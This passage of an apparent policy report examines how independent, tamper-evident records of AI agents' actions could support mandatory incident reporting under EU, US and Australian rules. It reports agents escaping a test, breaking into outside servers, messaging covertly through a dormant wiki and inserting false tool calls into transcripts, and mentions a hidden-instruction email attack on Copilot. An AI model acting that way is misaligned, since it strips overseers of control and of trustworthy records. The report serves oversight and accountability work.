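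In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used simulations to test how well sequence numbers work without heartbeats. When records disappeared one at a time, a method that counted gaps and estimated losses at the end of the log gave a 95% interval that contained the true number of actions about 95% of the time. When 5% of the actions bypassed the component that assigned the numbers, the interval almost never contained the true number. Heartbeats would not have revealed these actions, and they also don't reveal when a recorder deliberately omits an entry.

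Sequence numbers and heartbeats are good at revealing crashes, lost connections and a recorder that someone has turned off. They add so little overhead that every deployer should use them, but a component that the agent can't bypass, such as the gateway, should assign the numbers.

### Receipts from the destination

The service that receives an agent's request can provide evidence that neither the agent's vendor nor its deployer controls. It can issue a receipt confirming what it received, whereas a signed request is the sender's own confirmation of what it sent.

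Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a system of such receipts called Sello.

1. The agent presents an authorisation token, a signed pass that allows it to use the service. The token contains the deployer's public encryption key, and the agent can't replace the key without invalidating the signature.
2. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
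3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the deployer can read it, signs it, and adds it to a public log that witnesses check.
4. The deployer uses a hash of the token to find the receipts, then decrypts them and checks the signatures.

If csv-check.example had issued such a receipt, the billing firm could have compared the input hash with a hash of its own copy of customers.csv. Even an intruder who controlled the agent and every machine at the firm couldn't have forged the site's signature.

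In practice, the site would probably not have issued a receipt. It accepts files from anyone, so the agent needed no token, and without a token the site couldn't have determined whose key to use. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to provide receipts. A service could also collude with whoever runs the agent, and an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts.

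Receipts make the most sense where the deployer already has a contract with a service such as a payment company or cloud provider. The deployer can then require receipts, or at least access to the service's ordinary logs. A missing receipt would be a good reason to investigate if it should have come from such a service, but it means almost nothing if the service is an unknown website.

### Comparing separately made records

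Investigators should compare all of this evidence, checking each record against the others. An upload that appears in the proxy's log but not in the harness's log suggests that the harness's log is incomplete, while a command that appears only in the harness's log may never have run. Such a comparison could have exposed some of the false tool calls that agents added to transcripts in the Hugging Face case.

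Dai and colleagues tested such comparisons with a ledger that their test environment kept outside the harness. The ledger recorded the messages between the harness and the model, and the processes that ran. In the strictest test, where they fixed the rules before any of the records existed, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. No reader did nearly as well. On another set, with records in five formats, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations.

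The ledger also exposed a fault that the researchers had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, sometimes rejects a model's reply, for example because it contains several tool calls instead of one. It then leaves both the reply and the rejection out of its record. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the saved records looked complete. The researchers made small alterations to short coding sessions in an environment they controlled, so detection rates would probably be lower on a company's messier logs. But comparing records has such a large advantage over reading a single log that it should still be well worth the effort.

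The billing firm could compare its gateway and endpoint logs in the same way if the logs share an identifier for each action, or at least have accurate timestamps.

A mismatch between records doesn't always have an obvious cause. In an invented case from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments sent to outside addresses, but the mail gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Separate accounts for people and agents would help explain some of these mismatches.

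Comparison is also better at disproving a claim than at supporting one. If a firm says its agent never sends customers' data outside, one reliable record of an upload is enough to refute it. To support the claim, the firm would need records of every route the data could have taken.

### Estimating what both records missed

A firm can sometimes apply capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish, to estimate how many actions neither record contains. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish.

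Suppose the billing firm's gateway logged 900 outbound requests last month, its endpoint monitor logged 800, and 750 appeared in both logs.

| | In the endpoint log | Not in the endpoint log |
|---|---|---|
| In the gateway log | 750 | 150 |
| Not in the gateway log | 50 | Unknown |

The two logs together contain 900 + 800 − 750 = 950 different requests. The endpoint monitor recorded 750 of the gateway's 900 requests, or five sixths. If it also recorded five sixths of all requests, the total is 800 × 900 / 750 = 960, so about 10 requests are missing from both logs. A standard formula for the uncertainty gives a 95% interval of roughly 953 to 967 for the total, or between 3 and 17 requests missing from both.

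The estimate assumes that the two recorders miss requests independently of each other. Suppose both send their entries to the same server, which crashes while the agents make another 100 requests. The true total is then about 1,060, but the estimate is still 960 because the logs still contain 900 and 800 entries, with 750 in common. The estimate also omits requests that leave through a connection neither recorder covers, and web pages that the vendor's servers fetch for the agents. The firm could not detect any of these gaps from the figures alone.

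Matching errors can instead make the estimate too high. If clock differences prevented the firm from matching 30 of the 750 shared requests, it would calculate 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000 and look for 20 missing requests instead of 10.

Theodoro tested capture-recapture on replayed agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the programs that forwarded the logs. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run were missing from every record. The method estimated the total number of actions from two activity logs and a record of the end state, meaning the data and outgoing messages that remained when the agents had finished. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, and the typical error was about 4 actions out of roughly 330. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting all of those as failures would reduce the success rate to just under 90%.

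Most of the improvement came from the end-state record. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Both logs had lost many of the same entries in the same outages. The end state doesn't pass through the log-forwarding programs, so it misses actions for different reasons, such as an agent overwriting its own earlier work.

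Simulations showed that the method can fail without obvious signs. In one, an agent carried out 86% of its actions through scripts, and the logs contained only one entry per script. The interval then contained the true number 76% of the time. In another, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the end state. The interval then contained the true number just 19% of the time, although it was hardly any wider than before.

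The billing firm can best use the estimate to check its monitoring. If the estimate suggests that both recorders miss hundreds of requests a month, the firm should find out why. A low estimate is much weaker evidence, because it could also result from both recorders missing the same kinds of requests. No estimate can show whether the 14:05 upload was among the missing requests.

### Remote attestation

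The firm's own recorders cannot cover an agent that runs on the vendor's servers. Remote attestation could help, because it lets a distant party verify which software a computer has loaded.

1. The server's hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads.
2. The customer sends the server a random number.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a private key that only the chip holds. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old answer.
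4. The customer uses the chip maker's certificate to check the signature, then compares the hash with that of software it has examined or that someone it trusts has approved.

If a vendor published the code of its hosted harness, a customer could check that the code writes an entry before each tool call and sends the customer a copy. Attestation could then confirm that the server was running exactly that code. The vendor wouldn't have to publish its model. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server computes a hash of the secret weights and includes it in the signed evidence. The customer can trust this hash after verifying the program that computed it. By comparing hashes from two dates, the customer could tell whether the vendor had changed the model in between.

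Attestation doesn't show whether the software has mistakes or what happens on other machines the server passes work to. The customer also has to check that it is communicating with the attested server, for example by having the processor include the server's encryption key in what it signs.

Customers must trust the chip maker to protect its keys, certify only genuine chips and design them without serious flaws. They also need to consider who has physical access to the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from an up-to-date Intel system, and could then forge its attestations. A vendor that owns the servers could do the same, though a remote intruder couldn't. Attestation is therefore more convincing when another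 company runs the data centre.

Several consumer AI services use attestation. Apple introduced it in 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle its devices' more demanding AI requests. A device sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple designs both the chips and the software, so users have to trust it for both. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute followed in 2025. Smaller companies, such as Tinfoil, offer open-weight models on attested hardware.

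These services use attestation mainly to show that the operator can't read or keep users' data. A deployer that wants an agent's full history needs attestation that the server's software records every action and gives the customer a copy. The same hardware could support this, but the vendor would have to build the software and let outsiders examine it.

A provider can offer a weaker assurance by signing a statement that a particular reply belongs to a particular request. *AEX* (2026) proposes such statements but notes that they don't prove which model weights produced the reply or whether the provider added hidden instructions, and that a dishonest provider can sign a false statement.

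Without the provider's help, a customer can do little more than test the model's behaviour. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, found only one such test that customers can run alone. It compares the service's replies with those from a trusted copy of the model. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting various changes to the model. If the model's weights are secret, customers can only compare the service's current replies with its past ones. That comparison might show that the provider had changed the model, but it couldn't show that an upload was missing from the agent's log.

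## Which agent incidents must be reported, by whom and when

Even a company with a complete and accurate record of what its agent did may not have to report anything. Most reporting rules written for AI apply to companies that develop the most capable models, and only after serious harm. Lawyers still disagree about whether these rules covered the Hugging Face attack. A deployer such as the billing firm is more likely to have to report an incident under older personal data laws.

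### Incidents, hazards and near misses

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published definitions that governments could share. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities and the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In safety engineering, a near miss usually means an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, so it would count as a hazard. A reportable incident is an event that someone must report to an authority under a law or agreement.

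The billing upload is an incident because a stranger received customers' data without permission. If the firewall had blocked the connection, the same command would have been a near miss.

The Hugging Face attack began as a hazard and later became an incident. When OpenAI's responders noticed the scanning on 27 June, it had not yet harmed any outsider, but it could plausibly lead to a break-in like the one that followed two weeks later.

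The Medicare case is harder to classify, because neither the Australian government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records. It is an incident if unauthorised access to a government server is itself a harm, and a hazard otherwise. The access probably is a harm, since somebody has to investigate the server afterwards.

These distinctions matter because most laws require a report only after serious harm. They leave out hazards and many incidents.

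### The AI Act and the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act requires two groups to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

Both articles depend on one definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

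- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It obliges developers to track, document and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The AI Office could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

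OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it may not have had to. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) say the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the attack, which caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the attack was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. Commission guidance supports their conclusion by counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though Fischer and Presta point out that it isn't binding.

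OpenAI could also argue that Article 55 didn't cover the model. The article's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so an escape doesn't count as such testing.

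METR's finding that about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public could use, weakens both arguments. The case for a mandatory report would have been much weaker if every agent had been an unreleased research model, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage. The Medicare access fits Article 55 poorly in any case, because the agent was internal, the server was in Australia and the known harm was small.

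OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets deadlines for the requirement to report "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web notes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in ways nobody intended but does no measurable harm.

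It can be hard for outsiders to learn even whether a company has filed a report. For two months, OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026, reports that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. It adds that the company had also filed no formal report about a case that independent researchers had made public, its agents' activity at RubyGems, an online software registry.

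The two outlets seem to have relied on the same remarks. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying on 7 September that the Commission had received "an incident report from OpenAI". Regnier may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face. Somebody with access to the filing could quickly settle this, but the public has only the two conflicting news stories.

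### The AI Office's investigation

In October the AI Office began to use its new powers. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information. The investigation covers the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

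Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure of the attack insufficient. Constantin's account covers only documents that the companies supplied voluntarily, and it doesn't establish that the AI Office rejected OpenAI's incident report.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed the requests in Dublin on 14 October without naming the companies. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Lawyers quoted in the coverage object that the Act's research exemption exempts testing, so the investigation may determine how far Article 55 applies to developers' internal testing.

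*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Since the Commission had to ask for the number of incidents, it evidently couldn't get it from the reports it had received, and it depends on the companies' own records for the answer.

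### High-risk systems

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems and are not yet in effect. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). FEDIL's *AI Act update* lists the amendments as in force since 27 July 2026.

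A coding agent that repairs a billing script is not high-risk, so these rules would not have applied to the 14:05 upload. They would apply if the firm used an agent to rank job applicants in 2028. Under the Act, the firm would then be the deployer, and the provider would be the company that put the hiring system on the market under its own name. The provider may be the agent's vendor or another company that built a hiring product on the vendor's model.

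Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify which events to record, so a provider could reasonably log every tool call or only the final ranking. The Act sets a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and this list includes the start and end of each use.

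Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit entries for 180 days by default, which would be slightly too short because six months is always at least 181 days.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. There are also final deadlines:

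- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries

Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later.

The general 15-day limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The period could therefore start before the provider knows of the incident, if the deployer's monitoring detects it first. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must follow Article 73 itself.

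The Omnibus may not have delayed Article 73, which is in a later chapter than the rules on high-risk systems. This probably makes little difference, because a provider has nothing to report under Article 73 until the Act classifies its system as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those that lawmakers set out to delay.

### Logs "under their control"

Providers and deployers have to keep a system's logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so a deployer's duty to keep logs depends on who hosts the agent.

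If the hiring agent ran on the employer's own machines, the employer would control the transcripts and any exported telemetry. It would have to keep them for six months, but Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so the employer would be in breach unless somebody changed the setting. An employer that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware would control every log the system generated.

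If the vendor hosted the agent, it would control the log. When the vendor is also the provider, Article 19 requires it to keep that log, and the employer may have little to keep. The rules work less well when a third company builds the hiring product on the vendor's hosted agent. That company, not the vendor, is then the provider, but it may not control the full log. Article 25 partly closes this gap by requiring the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A careful provider would ask for the logs in that agreement.

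The Act doesn't define control. A transcript that the employer has fetched from the vendor is clearly under its control, but it is unclear whether one that it could fetch but hasn't is too. If only fetched transcripts count, an employer that never turns on the vendor's export has fewer records to keep than one that does, which rewards the less careful employer. Article 26 separately requires deployers to monitor the system, so an employer with no records would still have trouble showing that it had complied.

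The duty to keep logs also covers only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. An employer's firewall, proxy and endpoint logs come from other software, so Article 26 doesn't require the employer to keep them, even though they are the records that the agent's vendor can't change. The three articles on logs also don't require hashes, witnesses or any other protection against editing. The closest rule is in Article 73, which forbids a provider from altering the system in a way that might affect a later investigation of the causes before it informs the authorities.

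### Personal data

The billing firm already has a reporting duty under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, whether an agent or a person sent the file. The firm decides how its customers' data is used, so it must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the firm must also tell them without undue delay. The European Commission has proposed requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

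The firm became aware of the upload in week six, when a customer complained and the firm found the command in a log. It would then have three days to work out what had left the company and what to tell the authority, though it could supply details in stages. If it had kept no log and found nothing, it might never have become sure enough of a breach to report one.

Any company that handles data on the firm's behalf, which could include the vendor of a hosted agent, must tell the firm about a breach without undue delay after learning of it. The firm must also document every breach, including those it doesn't have to report, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a log of agents' actions.

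### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

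- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

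Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare access killed or injured anyone, or did damage on the scale of a catastrophe. The rule on deception fits the Hugging Face attack best. The agents' message board and attempts to alter transcripts could count as getting around controls, and the test measured hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would also have to show that this behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the definition.

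SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about unreleased models. A report must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, so OpenAI couldn't avoid reporting on the grounds that the model was unreleased. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services. Hugging Face could have sent one in July, but the law didn't require it to.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours. According to Fischer and Presta, both use essentially California's definition. New York's legislature first passed a wider definition, which covered a model acting on its own initiative if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The shorter deadline is of limited use if the definition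 excludes nearly everything that agents did in 2026.

### Bills in Congress

As of 30 November 2026, no US federal law clearly required a company to report that its agents had escaped, according to Fischer and Presta. Members of Congress had introduced several bills that would change this.

PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June. Developers of advanced AI would have to notify the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering an incident, and the department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Reportable incidents include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards. The bill doesn't require the attempt to succeed or harm anybody, so the scanning that OpenAI traced to its test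 on 27 June might have been reportable two weeks before the break-in.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes its independent audits and transparency reports for large developers. The bill would also give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including loss of control of a model, even if it caused no harm. The agents' escape from OpenAI's test would probably qualify. The bill would replace the reporting rules in the three state laws, which would be a substantial improvement for incidents like those of 2026.

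Another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report incidents and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The Stop Rogue AI Act covers logs, not incident reports. It directs the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for organisations that use agents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), these should cover "tamper-proof logs of the actions that agents take". In practice, NIST would presumably have to accept logs that are only tamper-evident.

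The sponsors introduced the bill on 9 September. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) summarizes the standards, listing an inventory of every agent, real-time monitoring, and proof of who built and operates each agent that is "not just a vendor's word". The summary doesn't mention logs. Federal agencies and contractors would have to include the safeguards when they buy and deploy agents, and the standards would be guidance for other companies. The bill comes closest of these proposals to requiring a vendor-independent record, but it doesn't require anyone to report what the record contains.

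Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Australia and the White House Accord

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. Recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. It sets no deadline. According to the article's headline, Australia will require incident reporting, but the recommendation is only to consider requiring it.

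Recommendation 4 is to find ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them. Recommendation 8 raises the possibility of a crime of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing it.

The government's public statements have gone further than the recommendations. Prime Minister Albanese promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. The duties it is considering for AI companies include rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of their models. A law that covered misaligned behaviour would probably have made the Medicare access reportable without proof of harm to patients, but Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the incident would have breached the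 proposed laws. The government has not published the review's findings.

Major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September 2026. Fischer and Presta name OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia as signatories and describe four layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check whether a developer keeps good logs and follows its own incident procedures, but an affected party wouldn't learn from the audit that an agent had been on its server.

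### When a deadline starts

Nearly all these deadlines run from the day a company discovers an incident, so they could have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI had documented the 18 June access by 12 August but emailed Services Australia only on 10 September. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August, so OpenAI would have missed both. But no deadline of this kind would have covered the 55 days before 12 August, when the evidence was in OpenAI's records but nobody had found it.

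| Rule and status | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Logs, and protection from alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, in force | Organisation responsible for the data | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Must document breaches; no specific duty to log agents' actions |
| AI Act, Article 55, in force | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Must track and document incidents; no rule on altering logs |
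| AI Act, Article 73; log rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider of a high-risk system; deployer must alert the provider and authorities | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Six months, if under the company's control; no explicit protection |
| California, SB 53, in force | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None required |
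| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Essentially California's | 72 hours | None that Fischer and Presta report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, US bill | Developers of advanced AI | Evasion of oversight, access to weights, other serious threats | 7 days | None that PYMNTS reports |
| FRONTIER Act, US bill | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident, including loss of control without harm | 72 hours | Independent audits for large developers |
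| Stop Rogue AI Act, US bill | Nobody | None | None | "Tamper-proof" logs in future standards, according to Axios |
| Australia, recommendations accepted | To be decided | May include misaligned behaviour and agents' cyber incidents | To be decided | None in the published plans that Bot Mutiny describes |
| White House Accord, voluntary | No reporting duty described | None described | None described; auditors by 31 December 2026 | Standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |

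## How independent records could support mandatory reporting

When the billing firm discovers the upload in week six, it has 72 hours under European data protection law to tell an authority what happened. The details it can provide by then depend mostly on what it recorded six weeks earlier. The authority also needs a way to check the firm's account.

### What investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's error to the airline's working habits. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

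- System factors are the developer's choices, such as training data, standing instructions and the design of the harness.
- Contextual factors are the circumstances of the task, such as vague instructions, excessive access or a web page with hidden commands.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that agents think like people.

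Training, the firm's setup and the agent's own judgement may all have contributed to the billing upload. Training may have rewarded finished repairs more than caution with data. The firm gave the agent a real customer file and an open internet connection. The agent may not have recognised the balances as private, or may have done so and uploaded the file anyway. The log entry for 14:05 would look the same in every case, but each cause needs a different remedy, and the firm can change only its own settings.

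Public information is rarely enough to distinguish between such causes. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether Copilot had misidentified the instructions as the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the prompts, the model's reasoning and a history of changes to Copilot's defences.

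Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies' incident reports name the exact model version and the tools involved, and include logs without personal details. Companies would also keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness, in case investigators ask for them.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report should contain when somebody attacks an agent. Their paper, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, argues that the report should describe the agent's whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of reasoning, tool calls and memory use that led to the harm. An incident with a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output, whereas an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. A report that began with the billing upload would leave out the error about a malformed line, which gave the agent a reason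 to look for a checking tool.

They also want reports to compare what an agent was allowed to do with what it did. For instance, the billing firm's policy might require an engineer to approve every network command, but the engineer might have switched approvals off. They also list the authentication tokens that the agent used, but a working token in a report could let a reader sign in as the agent, so the firm should report only a number that identifies the token.

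The list comes from expert opinion, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be compulsory. But it overlaps heavily with the list in the earlier paper, and together the two lists give a fair idea of what a deployer could supply.

| Information | What it would explain about the upload | Who has it if the agent runs on the firm's machines | Who has it if the vendor hosts the agent |
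|---|---|---|---|
| Request, messages and tool calls | What the engineer asked for and how the agent responded | Firm, through a gateway | Vendor; firm can fetch a copy |
| Programs started, files opened, connections | Whether the upload took place | Firm, if it monitors | Vendor |
| Permissions, accounts and approval settings | Whether the agent exceeded its authority | Firm | Firm and vendor |
| Web pages and stored memory the agent read | Whether something recommended the site | Firm, if it kept copies | Vendor |
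| Full reasoning | Whether the agent recognised the data as private | Vendor, if it encrypts the reasoning | Vendor |
| Training methods and recent changes to the model | Whether an update made such uploads likelier | Vendor | Vendor |
| The same model version, to run again | Whether the agent would repeat the upload | Vendor, once it withdraws the version | Vendor |
| The website's access log | Whether anyone else obtained the file | Website's operator | Website's operator |

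A firm that runs the agent on its own machines can establish most of what happened without the vendor, but much less about why the model acted as it did. That is enough for a first notice to an authority but not for a full analysis of the causes, which may be hard even for the vendor. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have together caused the problem.

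### The argument for a second record

The case for including independent records in a reporting law has four premises:

1. A company can report an incident only after somebody detects it.
2. If one company holds the only record, it largely controls what the authority learns.
3. A second, separate record lets the authority check the company's account.
4. Sealing a log, by giving regular checkpoints to a witness, preserves evidence before anyone knows it matters.

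If all four are true, a reporting law should work better when deployers keep sealed records that the vendor can't change.

Reporting depends on detection, but more records don't automatically lead to more detection. OpenAI had evidence of its agents' behaviour in June but didn't understand its significance. The billing firm's logs contained the upload for six weeks before anyone checked them. To bring about earlier reports, a law would have to make companies search their logs, for example through a weekly check of everything their agents had sent to unfamiliar sites. It could also count the reporting deadline from the day a careful company would have noticed the incident, although the authority might find that day hard to prove.

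Deployers' records don't help with incidents inside a vendor. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents happened to attack another company. A report that METR published in May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The report relied on non-public information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share. The only good remedies involve the vendors. A vendor could send checkpoints of its internal agents' logs to an outside witness, which would expose later changes but not omissions. It could also let outsiders test its monitoring. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks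 attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses.

Deployers also have a reason to avoid detection. A log that proves the upload may also prove that the firm carelessly gave an agent access to customers' data, so a cautious lawyer might recommend keeping fewer logs. Voluntary record-keeping is therefore likely to be weakest at the firms that most need it. A law could require a basic log for any agent that can reach personal data or spend money, and penalise firms that don't keep one, separately from any penalty for the incident. Good records can also reduce a firm's liability. If the agent had uploaded only 40 customers' details, a proxy log could show this. Without one, the firm might have to warn all 4,000.

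In several cases from 2026, the vendor controlled what others could learn about the incident, though seldom completely. METR's investigators worked from transcripts that OpenAI chose. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication, and Redwood Research notes that checking the report's claims was outside the investigators' remit. But OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had already announced it. A vendor has the most control when it hosts the agent and the affected party notices nothing, as seems to have happened with the Medicare portal.

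A second record is useful for checking the first only if it covers the same events and comes from different software, so an exported copy of the vendor's own log wouldn't count. The authority also needs people who can interpret differences between records, such as those between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may not have enough technical staff for this work.

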